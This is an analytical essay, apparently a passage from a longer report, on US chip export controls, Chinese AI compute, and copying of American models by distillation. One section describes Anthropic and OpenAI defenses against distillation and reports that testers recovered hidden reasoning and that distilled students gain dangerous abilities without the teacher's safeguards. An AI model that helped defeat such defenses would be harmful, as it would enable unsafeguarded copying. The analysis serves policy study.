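This rate is plausible. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, and if better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. With growth in the amount of compute alone, a 16-fold shortage would cause a 24-month delay.

Because the formula uses logarithms, halving the delay is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio. A developer with a sixteenth of its rival's compute then keeps up as if it had a quarter. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But these estimates probably share much of their evidence,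 since there are few experiments. ChinaTalk says the institute also used DeepSeek's R1 results to calibrate its figure.

The size of the missing lead depends heavily on the growth rate. In the table, compute always grows fourfold a year, but the rate at which methods improve varies.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Expected lead | Left to explain if the gap is 6.5 months |
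|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 24 months | 17.5 months |
| 3.25-fold | 13-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 10.5 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 9 months | 2.5 months |

Ho's best guess in early 2026 was that methods improve tenfold a year. If he is right, and Chinese developers share fully in that improvement, distillation can account for at most 2.5 months of the difference. The size of the gap is also uncertain. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months to the usual estimate of seven, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release. A nine-month gap would be only four months shorter than the expected 13.

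Factors other than distillation could also explain the missing months. If Chinese developers were twice as efficient as American ones, that would account for 3.2 months at 13-fold growth, or about half of the missing 6.5. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in RL rather than to copying. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference, though many of them work in the United States. Chinese developers might also put a larger share of their chips into a few flagship models. If that reduced the ratio for those models from 16 to 8, the expected lead would fall to less than 10 months.

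Like Ho, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers find better methods faster than American ones. It gives more weight to other benefits of being behind. Specialist companies sell new datasets and RL environments to leading developers at a premium, then sell them more widely months later, so a developer that waits can get similar training material for much less money. Research ideas also spread, and some secrets may be stolen. ChinaTalk thinks that distillation and these other benefits together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

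Smuggled and rented chips are a poor explanation for the missing months, because the institute already included them in its estimate of Chinese compute. They could be the explanation only if the institute undercounted them.

ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps. Much of the alleged copying targeted the same skill, which gives some support to the view that distillation helped narrow the gap. But programs are also easy to check automatically, so Chinese developers' own reinforcement learning should work well for coding too.

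Comparing companies would help more. Interconnected argues that independent startups distill because they lack data, while large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later disclosures weaken that distinction, since the highest count by far was for Alibaba, one of the largest companies. ByteDance is now a more useful case. If its models fall several months further behind Alibaba's while the two have similar amounts of compute, distillation is probably worth about that much. Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the 6.5 months as the combined value of everything besides chip count that helps Chinese developers.

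### The defenses of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy. Both now hide the full reasoning behind an answer, which is the most valuable part for training a student model. They also run classifiers that look for signs of large-scale copying. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organization so it can ban them together, and it asks some users to verify their identity. It has also begun charging for requests that its model refuses as distillation attempts.

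Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies are judging their own defenses, and Anthropic can't count copying that it fails to detect. Anthropic expects that determined developers will eventually find ways around the measures.

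Even a 99 percent cut might leave enough data for some purposes. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But DeepSeek's examples contained full reasoning from a model it owned, and matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one on mathematics tests. The remaining exchanges should therefore be less useful than a comparison by count would imply.

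The defenses cost Anthropic perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. The company says it accepts the loss for security reasons. In its own research, it found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. This matters for a government trying to deny China a capability, because a student can be dangerous without being as good as its teacher.

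The strongest defense is to withhold a model altogether. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos, which it doesn't offer to the public. But a company that withholds its best model gives up most of the income from it, and ordinary customers can't use the model for legitimate work.

The coming year should show how much distillation helped Chinese developers. If they lose most of their access to American outputs and the gap barely changes, the Institute for Progress's estimate was too high. But the new limits on rented chips took effect in November 2026, soon after the new defenses, which makes the effect of distillation harder to measure. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Such delays would widen the gap even if distillation continued.

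### Can a follower overtake by copying?

Distillation trains a student to reproduce what its teacher would write and doesn't reward it for giving better answers. A student can still beat its teacher on some tasks. The White House's April memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A developer can improve the student by combining several teachers, filtering out their mistakes and adding its own RL. Leading developers also use RL to improve their models, and it takes compute.

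Copying is therefore worth most to a developer that is well behind. In the Institute for Progress's estimate, distillation makes up for a factor of four in compute while the student trails by 6.5 months. As the student gets closer, it has less to learn from its teacher, so this factor shrinks toward one. A Chinese developer that caught up would again have a sixteenth of its rival's compute and no better model to copy. It could move ahead only if its own methods were more than 16 times as efficient as its rival's, or if it got many more chips. Ho makes the related point that copying can bring a developer close enough for a breakthrough of its own to put it ahead.

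Developers who copy stronger models also depend on how quickly those models come out. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each new model back for another six months of safety testing. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. This assumes that they couldn't keep improving at the same speed through their own research, and that assumption has the least evidence of any part of the argument.

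Some Chinese executives see that dependence as a reason to stop copying. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original, according to *The Imitation Trap* in the newsletter AI Under Heaven. At ByteDance, Zhang reportedly argued that distillation reproduces what Claude can already do and makes it hard to surpass the leaders, though The Information reported that he also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Researchers at other Chinese companies worry that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, developers that relied on copying will lack the infrastructure to take part.

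ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it earns money elsewhere. A startup whose income depends on its latest model has less freedom to do so, even if it agrees with Zhang about what copying leads to.

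## Are Chinese developers held back by a lack of chips?

Chinese developers get computing power by buying Chinese chips, importing American ones under license, using smuggled ones, or renting chips in foreign data centers. Nobody publishes a full count, so every national total is an estimate.

### How much compute China has

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. According to ServerNews, the institute counted Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, and US-designed chips would supply about 65 percent of the 2027 total. Mint reports that the institute attributes 24 percent of China's current compute to renting abroad and 22 percent to smuggling, which leaves a little over half for Chinese chips and legal imports.

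Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The gap between the low and high estimates is more than a quarter of the institute's total for 2026. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

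American prosecutions confirm that chips are being smuggled but cover only part of the trade. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling offenses involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief. At Amodei's price of $20,000 per chip, even the $2.5 billion scheme that prosecutors alleged in March 2026 would be about 125,000 chips, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Inspections are rare and can fail. The US had eight export-control officers worldwide in 2025, according to Mint. One of them visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's servers and saw dummies with labels peeled from the real ones, according to an indictment.

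Other estimates of the total vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two from April 2026, one based on chip supplies and one on the work that Chinese companies need chips for. They are almost the same, but the second involved a lot of guesswork and appeared a day after the first, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast by IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, of 2,576.5 exaflops. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, and half as many if it counts 8-bit ones.

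| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, implied by its smuggling estimate | End of 2025 | 2 million |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | April 2026 | 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | 2.8 million |
| IDC and Inspur, if 16-bit | 2026 | 2.6 million |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, implied by its rental estimate | November 2026 | 6 million |

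The last figure comes from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly a fifth of their supply. China was adding chips quickly during 2026, which explains some of the spread between April and November.

Licensed sales could have added a lot more. Reuters counts nearly 900,000 chips as approved. If each were equivalent to one H100, together they would equal about a fifth of the institute's total for 2026. But by November Beijing had let far fewer onto the mainland.

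The institute made its forecast before the United States restricted renting. It expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Without any rented chips, China would still have about 6 million in 2027, compared with 3.6 million in 2026. Ending all foreign rentals would therefore slow the growth of China's compute but not stop it, if the other sources grew as forecast.

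### Whether one developer has millions of chips

Amodei expected the most powerful AI to require millions of chips. By most of these estimates, China as a whole now has the equivalent of millions of H100s. But dozens of companies, universities and government bodies share them, and a single developer would need a large share of them to train a model on that scale.

No public evidence shows that any Chinese developer has even a million chips. ChinaTalk notes that all the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is about what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. ByteDance may rent the most. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of these rented chips are, and earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for a total of 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Southeast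 Asia, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

Other known clusters are much smaller. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle, but Oracle canceled the deal in early November. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese industrial policy also spreads chips thinly among companies, an allocation that RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes as inefficient.

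Rented chips are more useful for training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six leading models.

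### What the capability gap shows

Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap can change a lot within a few months. Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek's V3.2 in December all scored about 145 on the index. Over the same period, the best American score rose from 147 to 154.

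The length of the gap also depends on the dates used. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly lower than o3 and appeared almost seven months after o3's release, or more than ten after its announcement. The ranking of the two models is also uncertain because their plausible score ranges overlap (142.8 to 147.0 for K2 Thinking and 144.5 to 148.8 for o3).

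Public benchmarks can understate the gap. Heffernan cites a Stanford report that put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one in user votes on Arena in March 2026. But the percentage means little, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464, and a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Many everyday questions are too easy to separate two strong models. The difference was much larger on the harder hacking tests that the British and American governments gave Kimi K3. American companies also keep some of their best models private, which no public comparison includes.

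Other problems can make the gap look too large. A Chinese developer may finish a model but lack the chips to serve it to customers, so a late release doesn't always mean the model was trained late. The choice of tests also affects the measured gap. Tom's Hardware reports that in late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one for invented answers. By Raschka's measure, the same Kimi model was only 93 days behind.

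### Chips or money

Even an exact measurement of the gap wouldn't show what caused it. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese startups are short of compute because of both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that large American tech companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. Even if Chinese companies could buy any chip at the American price, they could still buy far fewer than American companies on that budget.

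Prices suggest that chips are the tighter limit for the richest Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia B300s, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, sold for $2.8 million in China. Part of the markup pays smugglers for their risk, but buyers would have no reason to pay it if they could get the chips legally. Chinese customers had also ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027.

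Startups face both limits. A source told CNBC that Moonshot had been asked to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Export controls can also make capital scarcer, since investors have less reason to fund a company that may not be able to buy the chips it needs.

Beijing has caused some of the shortage by holding back H200s that Washington approved. This matters when judging American policy, but much less when testing whether AI progress depends on compute, because a developer without enough chips has the same problem whichever government caused the shortage.

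Chinese developers also have fewer staff. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. She argues that a compute shortage makes it harder to recruit Chinese researchers working in the United States, because they would have less freedom to try new ideas. Salaries at Chinese developers are also far lower, and a larger supply of chips wouldn't fix that.

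### What Chinese developers say

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him saying that meeting daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute". The Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16-fold difference falls near the bottom of his range.

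Lin's second point may matter more, because serving customers can make the shortage much worse for researchers. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese developer has 10 and must use 8 to serve customers. The Chinese developer has a tenth of the American developer's total compute but only a twenty-fifth of its research compute.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, told the same conference that the gap might be widening because American companies had not released many of their models. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, was more optimistic and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years. He agreed that China needed advanced chipmaking, but also wanted more basic research and willingness to take risks.

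These executives have reasons to exaggerate the shortage. A shortage gives them an excuse for weaker models and may help persuade Beijing to subsidize computing power or allow more Nvidia imports. They also have reasons to play it down. Investors and customers want to hear that a company can keep up, Beijing wants Chinese chips to succeed, and a company that uses restricted chips won't want to say so. Moonshot, for example, credited Kimi K3's improvement to the model's design. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large.

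Companies' actions are better evidence, because they cost money. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report that the two companies had been training models in Southeast Asia to get access to better Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to train in China. To prepare for a future shortage, DeepSeek also had Huawei engineers at its headquarters adapting hardware and software for later training runs.

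### The November 2026 rule

The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, 2026, targets this renting. According to National Law Review, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know the data center will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the data center will give such access.

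A total of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. That is a small number for a frontier developer, but still useful. That many chips could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months at the speed DeepSeek achieved, though V4-Pro would take more than 14 months.

The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centers that share work, so developers can't avoid it by splitting a training run between sites. It also covers access through intermediaries and chips installed before the rule took effect. Jones Day says renting the chips through a non-Chinese company to train a model for a Chinese company also requires a license.

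The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely smuggling routes. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license. For some of them, the deadline is February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk says the bureau has not stated what factors it will consider.

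The rule exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, videos or posts to show a user. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says companies must report their use of this exemption. The exemption could cover a very large amount of computing, because ByteDance and Alibaba run recommender systems and also develop AI models, and the same chips can do both. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule also appears not to cover data centers in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

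A court challenge could also weaken the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

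### The first signs

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Anonymous sources partly blamed better defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* says Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart, so K4 would otherwise be due around January.

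The rule can't explain all of this, since GLM-5.5 was probably late before November 19 and existing rental contracts can continue until February. But renting had already become harder. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, with existing contracts exempt.

The rental market reacted before any effect could appear in model releases. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to Mint, the Malaysian arm of Damac, which provides infrastructure for Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase one day after the rule took effect. The rental price of a B300 also fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, according to The Business Times. The price drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, though prices can fall for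 other reasons.

### What to look for by mid-2027

If the capability gap widens, the cause could be the limits on renting compute or the new defenses against distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that less distillation data should slow post-training, and therefore updates to existing models, while less rented compute should slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

Comparing companies should help separate the effects, because they don't all depend equally on rented chips and copying.

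| Developer | Use of chips abroad | Copying from American models |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Heavy | Founder told staff to stop in July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Little known | 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, according to Anthropic |
| Moonshot and Alibaba | Heavy | Large campaigns, according to Anthropic |

If ByteDance's new flagship models slip after February while DeepSeek keeps its pace, a lack of chips is the more likely cause. If DeepSeek slows and ByteDance doesn't, copying probably mattered more. Moonshot and Alibaba are poor test cases because both changes affect them. ByteDance is also an imperfect test case because the recommender exemption may let it keep many of its chips.

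The national gap is a weaker test. Suppose the rule removed all rented chips, and with them a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. At the 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute that the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, Chinese developers would fall behind by only about another two months:

12 × ln(1.5) / ln(13) ≈ 1.9.

The gap has moved by more than that before. ChinaTalk expects a larger effect over time, with each additional 10 percent of rented compute that the rule blocks delaying China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. It expects the delay in capability to be smaller.

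The predicted effect on individual developers is large enough to test. By the same formula, a company that lost three quarters of its compute would fall about six and a half months behind its earlier schedule. It would count strongly against the assumption that AI progress depends on compute if Moonshot loses most of its chips abroad and still releases a much larger, newly pretrained K4 by early summer, close behind the best American models. A delay of half a year or more at both Moonshot and ByteDance, with no similar delay at DeepSeek, would be good evidence for the assumption.

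Either result would depend on how much compute the companies had lost. The government may grant many licenses, or Chinese companies may rent compute in Virginia instead. Industry officials told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. If a training run takes three months, as Ho estimates, a model released in April could have finished pretraining before the February deadline, so the first useful evidence would come from flagship models released in June or later.

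## What a less compute-hungry kind of AI would do to the strategy

DeepSeek made an existing kind of AI cheaper. V3 and R1 work much like the best American models, so American developers could make the same savings within months. Some prominent researchers expect a quite different kind of AI to replace language models. If they are right, scaling laws and estimates of algorithmic progress may be little help in predicting how many chips the next kind of AI will need.

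### Three predictions of a new method

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped create modern computer vision, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. He wants to build "world models", which take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict the next state. A system could then compare several actions before choosing one. It would learn from video, audio and other sensor data instead of large amounts of text.

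LeCun has a stake in this prediction. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, some of it from Nvidia. His argument also doesn't imply AI will need fewer chips, since video contains far more data than text.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research" after about five years in which companies mostly scaled up a known method. He doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalize far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, and he takes this as evidence that a better way of learning exists.

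He also thinks researchers can find it without the largest clusters. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. But he accepts that more compute helps a developer build the best finished system. His own company had raised $3 billion, while OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, according to public estimates Patel cited.

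Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a much stronger claim in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, simple enough for its design to fit in the genome, and that this algorithm was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He guesses that an AI built on similar principles could train from scratch and run at human level on about one gaming graphics card. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 40 percent of its peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the compute used to pretrain V3.

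The brain is good evidence that very efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have not worked out how the cortex learns despite decades of work and billions of dollars, and he thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. His hardware estimate also depends on how much computing the brain does. Sutskever grants that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make brain-like AI harder to build.

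### What happened to earlier methods

The usual reply is that developers have scaled up new methods as soon as they worked. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Reinforcement learning followed the same course. Sutskever called this a move from one type of scaling to another.

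But this history is biased toward methods that benefit from scale, because developers stop investing in the others. Byrnes notes that the Transformer and the older LSTM follow different scaling curves, and he expects the next method to have a different curve again. Companies with many chips would almost certainly try a promising method on a large cluster. It is uncertain how much the larger cluster would help, and the effect on the controls depends on that.

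### A cheaper method that still rewards more chips

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for any level of performance by a factor of 1,000, and extra chips still improve the model. Once both countries know the method, the ratio of their effective compute is the same as before, so a chip advantage can still produce a lead.

Fixed limits, however, would become far too loose to deny China a capability. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers allows Chinese companies the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a license. With the new method, a cluster of that size could do what now takes 758,000 H100s.

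The American lead would probably shrink at first, because nobody would start at full scale. Suppose the first good model needs 1,000 chips, a Chinese developer can get 100,000, and its American rival can get a million. If both increase their training runs tenfold every four months, they can keep pace for eight months, and who is ahead depends on skill. After that the Chinese developer has no more chips to add, while the American one can make another tenfold increase. The spread of reasoning models resembled the early part of this example, but the gap had not clearly widened again by the end of 2026.

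Officials would also have to check whether their chip rules still limited the right properties. A model that learned continuously from video might depend more on memory than on arithmetic speed. Controls on chipmaking equipment would need less revision, since mass-producing almost any advanced processor takes similar machines.

### A method whose returns flatten early

The controls would affect model quality much less if a modest cluster could get nearly all the benefit of a new method. In the usual scaling law, the removable part of the error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute. The table compares two developers, with that part of the error set to 100 percent at one unit of compute.

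| Exponent α | Error with 1,000 units | Error with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With the higher exponent, both models are so good that few users would notice a difference on short tasks, though they could on long ones. If the error is the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the weaker model completes a 1,000-step task about 37 percent of the time and the stronger one about 90 percent. Returns can therefore be valuable in practice even when they look flat on a simple test.

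In Byrnes's version, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the most powerful AI. He thinks knowing where the giant data centers are would then help governments only slightly. Barnett and Scher raise a related problem for governments that hope to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Governments can probably find and disrupt such projects now, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but a method that needed far fewer would make the projects easier to hide.

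Equipment controls wouldn't restore the lead in models, since China already has enough chips and chipmaking machines for modest clusters. The lead would depend on who discovered the method and how long they kept it secret. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, which would make the method hard to keep secret.

Total compute could still matter a lot for deployment. If one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI, China would have enough compute in 2026 to run about 14 million copies, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate. A country with six times as much compute could run more than 80 million. Chip controls would limit how many copies China could run, but they would not prevent harm that only a few copies could cause.

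### A shortage of electricity or experience

Extra chips are worth little to a company that can't power them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists power and capital among the things that could slow compute growth. The AI Futures Project says China has a "big energy advantage", though it expects the United States to find enough power through 2028. It also points out that AI needs electricity only because it needs chips.

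Chips could therefore still limit AI development in China while electricity limited it in the United States. If American companies owned five times as many chips as Chinese companies but could power only four fifths of them, their lead in working chips would fall from five to one to four to one. China's spare electricity wouldn't narrow the gap further unless China got more chips. American companies would lose little by selling the chips they couldn't power, so pressure to relax the controls would grow just when each sale helped China most.

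Cheap electricity would also make up for one weakness of Chinese chips, which use more power per operation because they are made with older manufacturing processes. But equipment controls would limit how many chips Chinese factories could make. The AI Futures Project thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, when it might have both plenty of power and large numbers of its own chips.

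Data from the physical world could replace compute as the scarce resource, especially if LeCun is right that AI needs to learn from it. Robots, vehicles and factory machines collect this data at a limited speed, so a country's lead would depend on how many of them it had and when it began collecting. China's large manufacturing sector could give it an advantage. Export controls on data center chips would not cover many of the simpler processors inside these machines, and China can make simpler processors without the most advanced equipment.

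Compute can partly replace experience, though. Sutskever notes that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, and a good world model would let a system practice actions without taking them in the real world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites a finding that most algorithmic progress has helped developers get more out of the same data. If that continues, data may not become the input that limits progress.

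### AI systems that do the research

AI systems that do research would be another use for chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models and that this is speeding up its work. It says the trend, taken far enough and "given enough compute", leads to a system that can design its successor by itself. Anthropic sells these models and supports chip controls, so its account deserves independent checking.

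*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out when this feedback would make progress speed up without any growth in staff or chips. In simplified notation, the condition is

s + q × r > 1.

Each of the three terms is a percentage change. When algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, s is the direct change in the pace of further improvements, and q is the change in the capability of AI models. When capability rises by 1 percent, r is the change in the pace of improvements. With invented values of 0.5 for s, 0.5 for q and 0.8 for r, the total, s + q × r, is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If r rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower r, because AI researchers would have to wait to test their ideas.

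The paper also estimates roughly, from real data, that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reported gains suggest the increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Over ten points, research productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 percent and fourfold at 15 percent. Two of the paper's economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the estimate "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

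In the AI Futures Project's model of AI research, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, speed up progress only 25-fold because they share a fixed amount of compute. The project concludes that China would gain little from having two to four times as much human talent. But if research speed follows a constant power of the number of researchers, the 25-fold figure implies that four times as many would make progress almost twice as fast.

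Under the same assumption, automation could increase the value of chips. Suppose two countries have equally many human researchers, one has ten times as many chips, and doubling both researchers and chips doubles research output. The country with more chips then produces about 3.4 times as much research. If AI systems replace the researchers, and the number of AI systems depends on the supply of chips, it produces ten times as much.

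A government that expected this would worry about chips for inference as much as chips for training. The H200s that Washington has approved for Chinese companies could run AI systems that do research as well as serve customers. Limits on total compute would suit this case better than limits on individual chips. New equipment controls might take effect too slowly, because chips already installed could determine who pulled ahead.

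A large lead in automated research might still not last. The other side could steal or copy what the AI systems discovered, which might include a method that needs few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also warns that AI systems might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. The leader would then gain less economic or military power than its research progress suggested.

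### Early signs

Each possibility should leave different evidence, though none of the signs is conclusive.

| What is changing | Early sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper method still rewards more chips | A small team takes the lead, then larger developers overtake it with the same method | Larger developers have better data or staff |
| Returns flatten early | Small teams match the best models without copying, and much larger training runs add little | The tests are too easy to show a difference |
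| Another input becomes binding | Companies leave chips idle while paying more for power or real-world data | Construction delays or weak demand |
| AI does the research | Progress speeds up while staff and compute barely grow | People make one unusually good discovery |

To show that it had matched a large team without copying, a small team would need to publish its training data, or at least show that the data contained no outputs from stronger models. It would also need to reach the leaders' level at about the same time they did, because reaching last year's level with fewer chips is normal progress.

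A fall in the leading developers' total spending on chips would be stronger evidence. A drop in the compute used for one training run, as happened with GPT-5, would not be enough. Total spending could also fall because credit was expensive or because companies had bought too many chips earlier, but a two-year fall would be hard to explain that way if models kept improving and user demand kept growing. The big American companies' investment plans for 2026 pointed to higher spending.

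AI developers have the best evidence on AI-run research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds how long an improvement takes to make research more productive. If that took less time, improvements would build on each other faster, unless further ones were also becoming harder to find.

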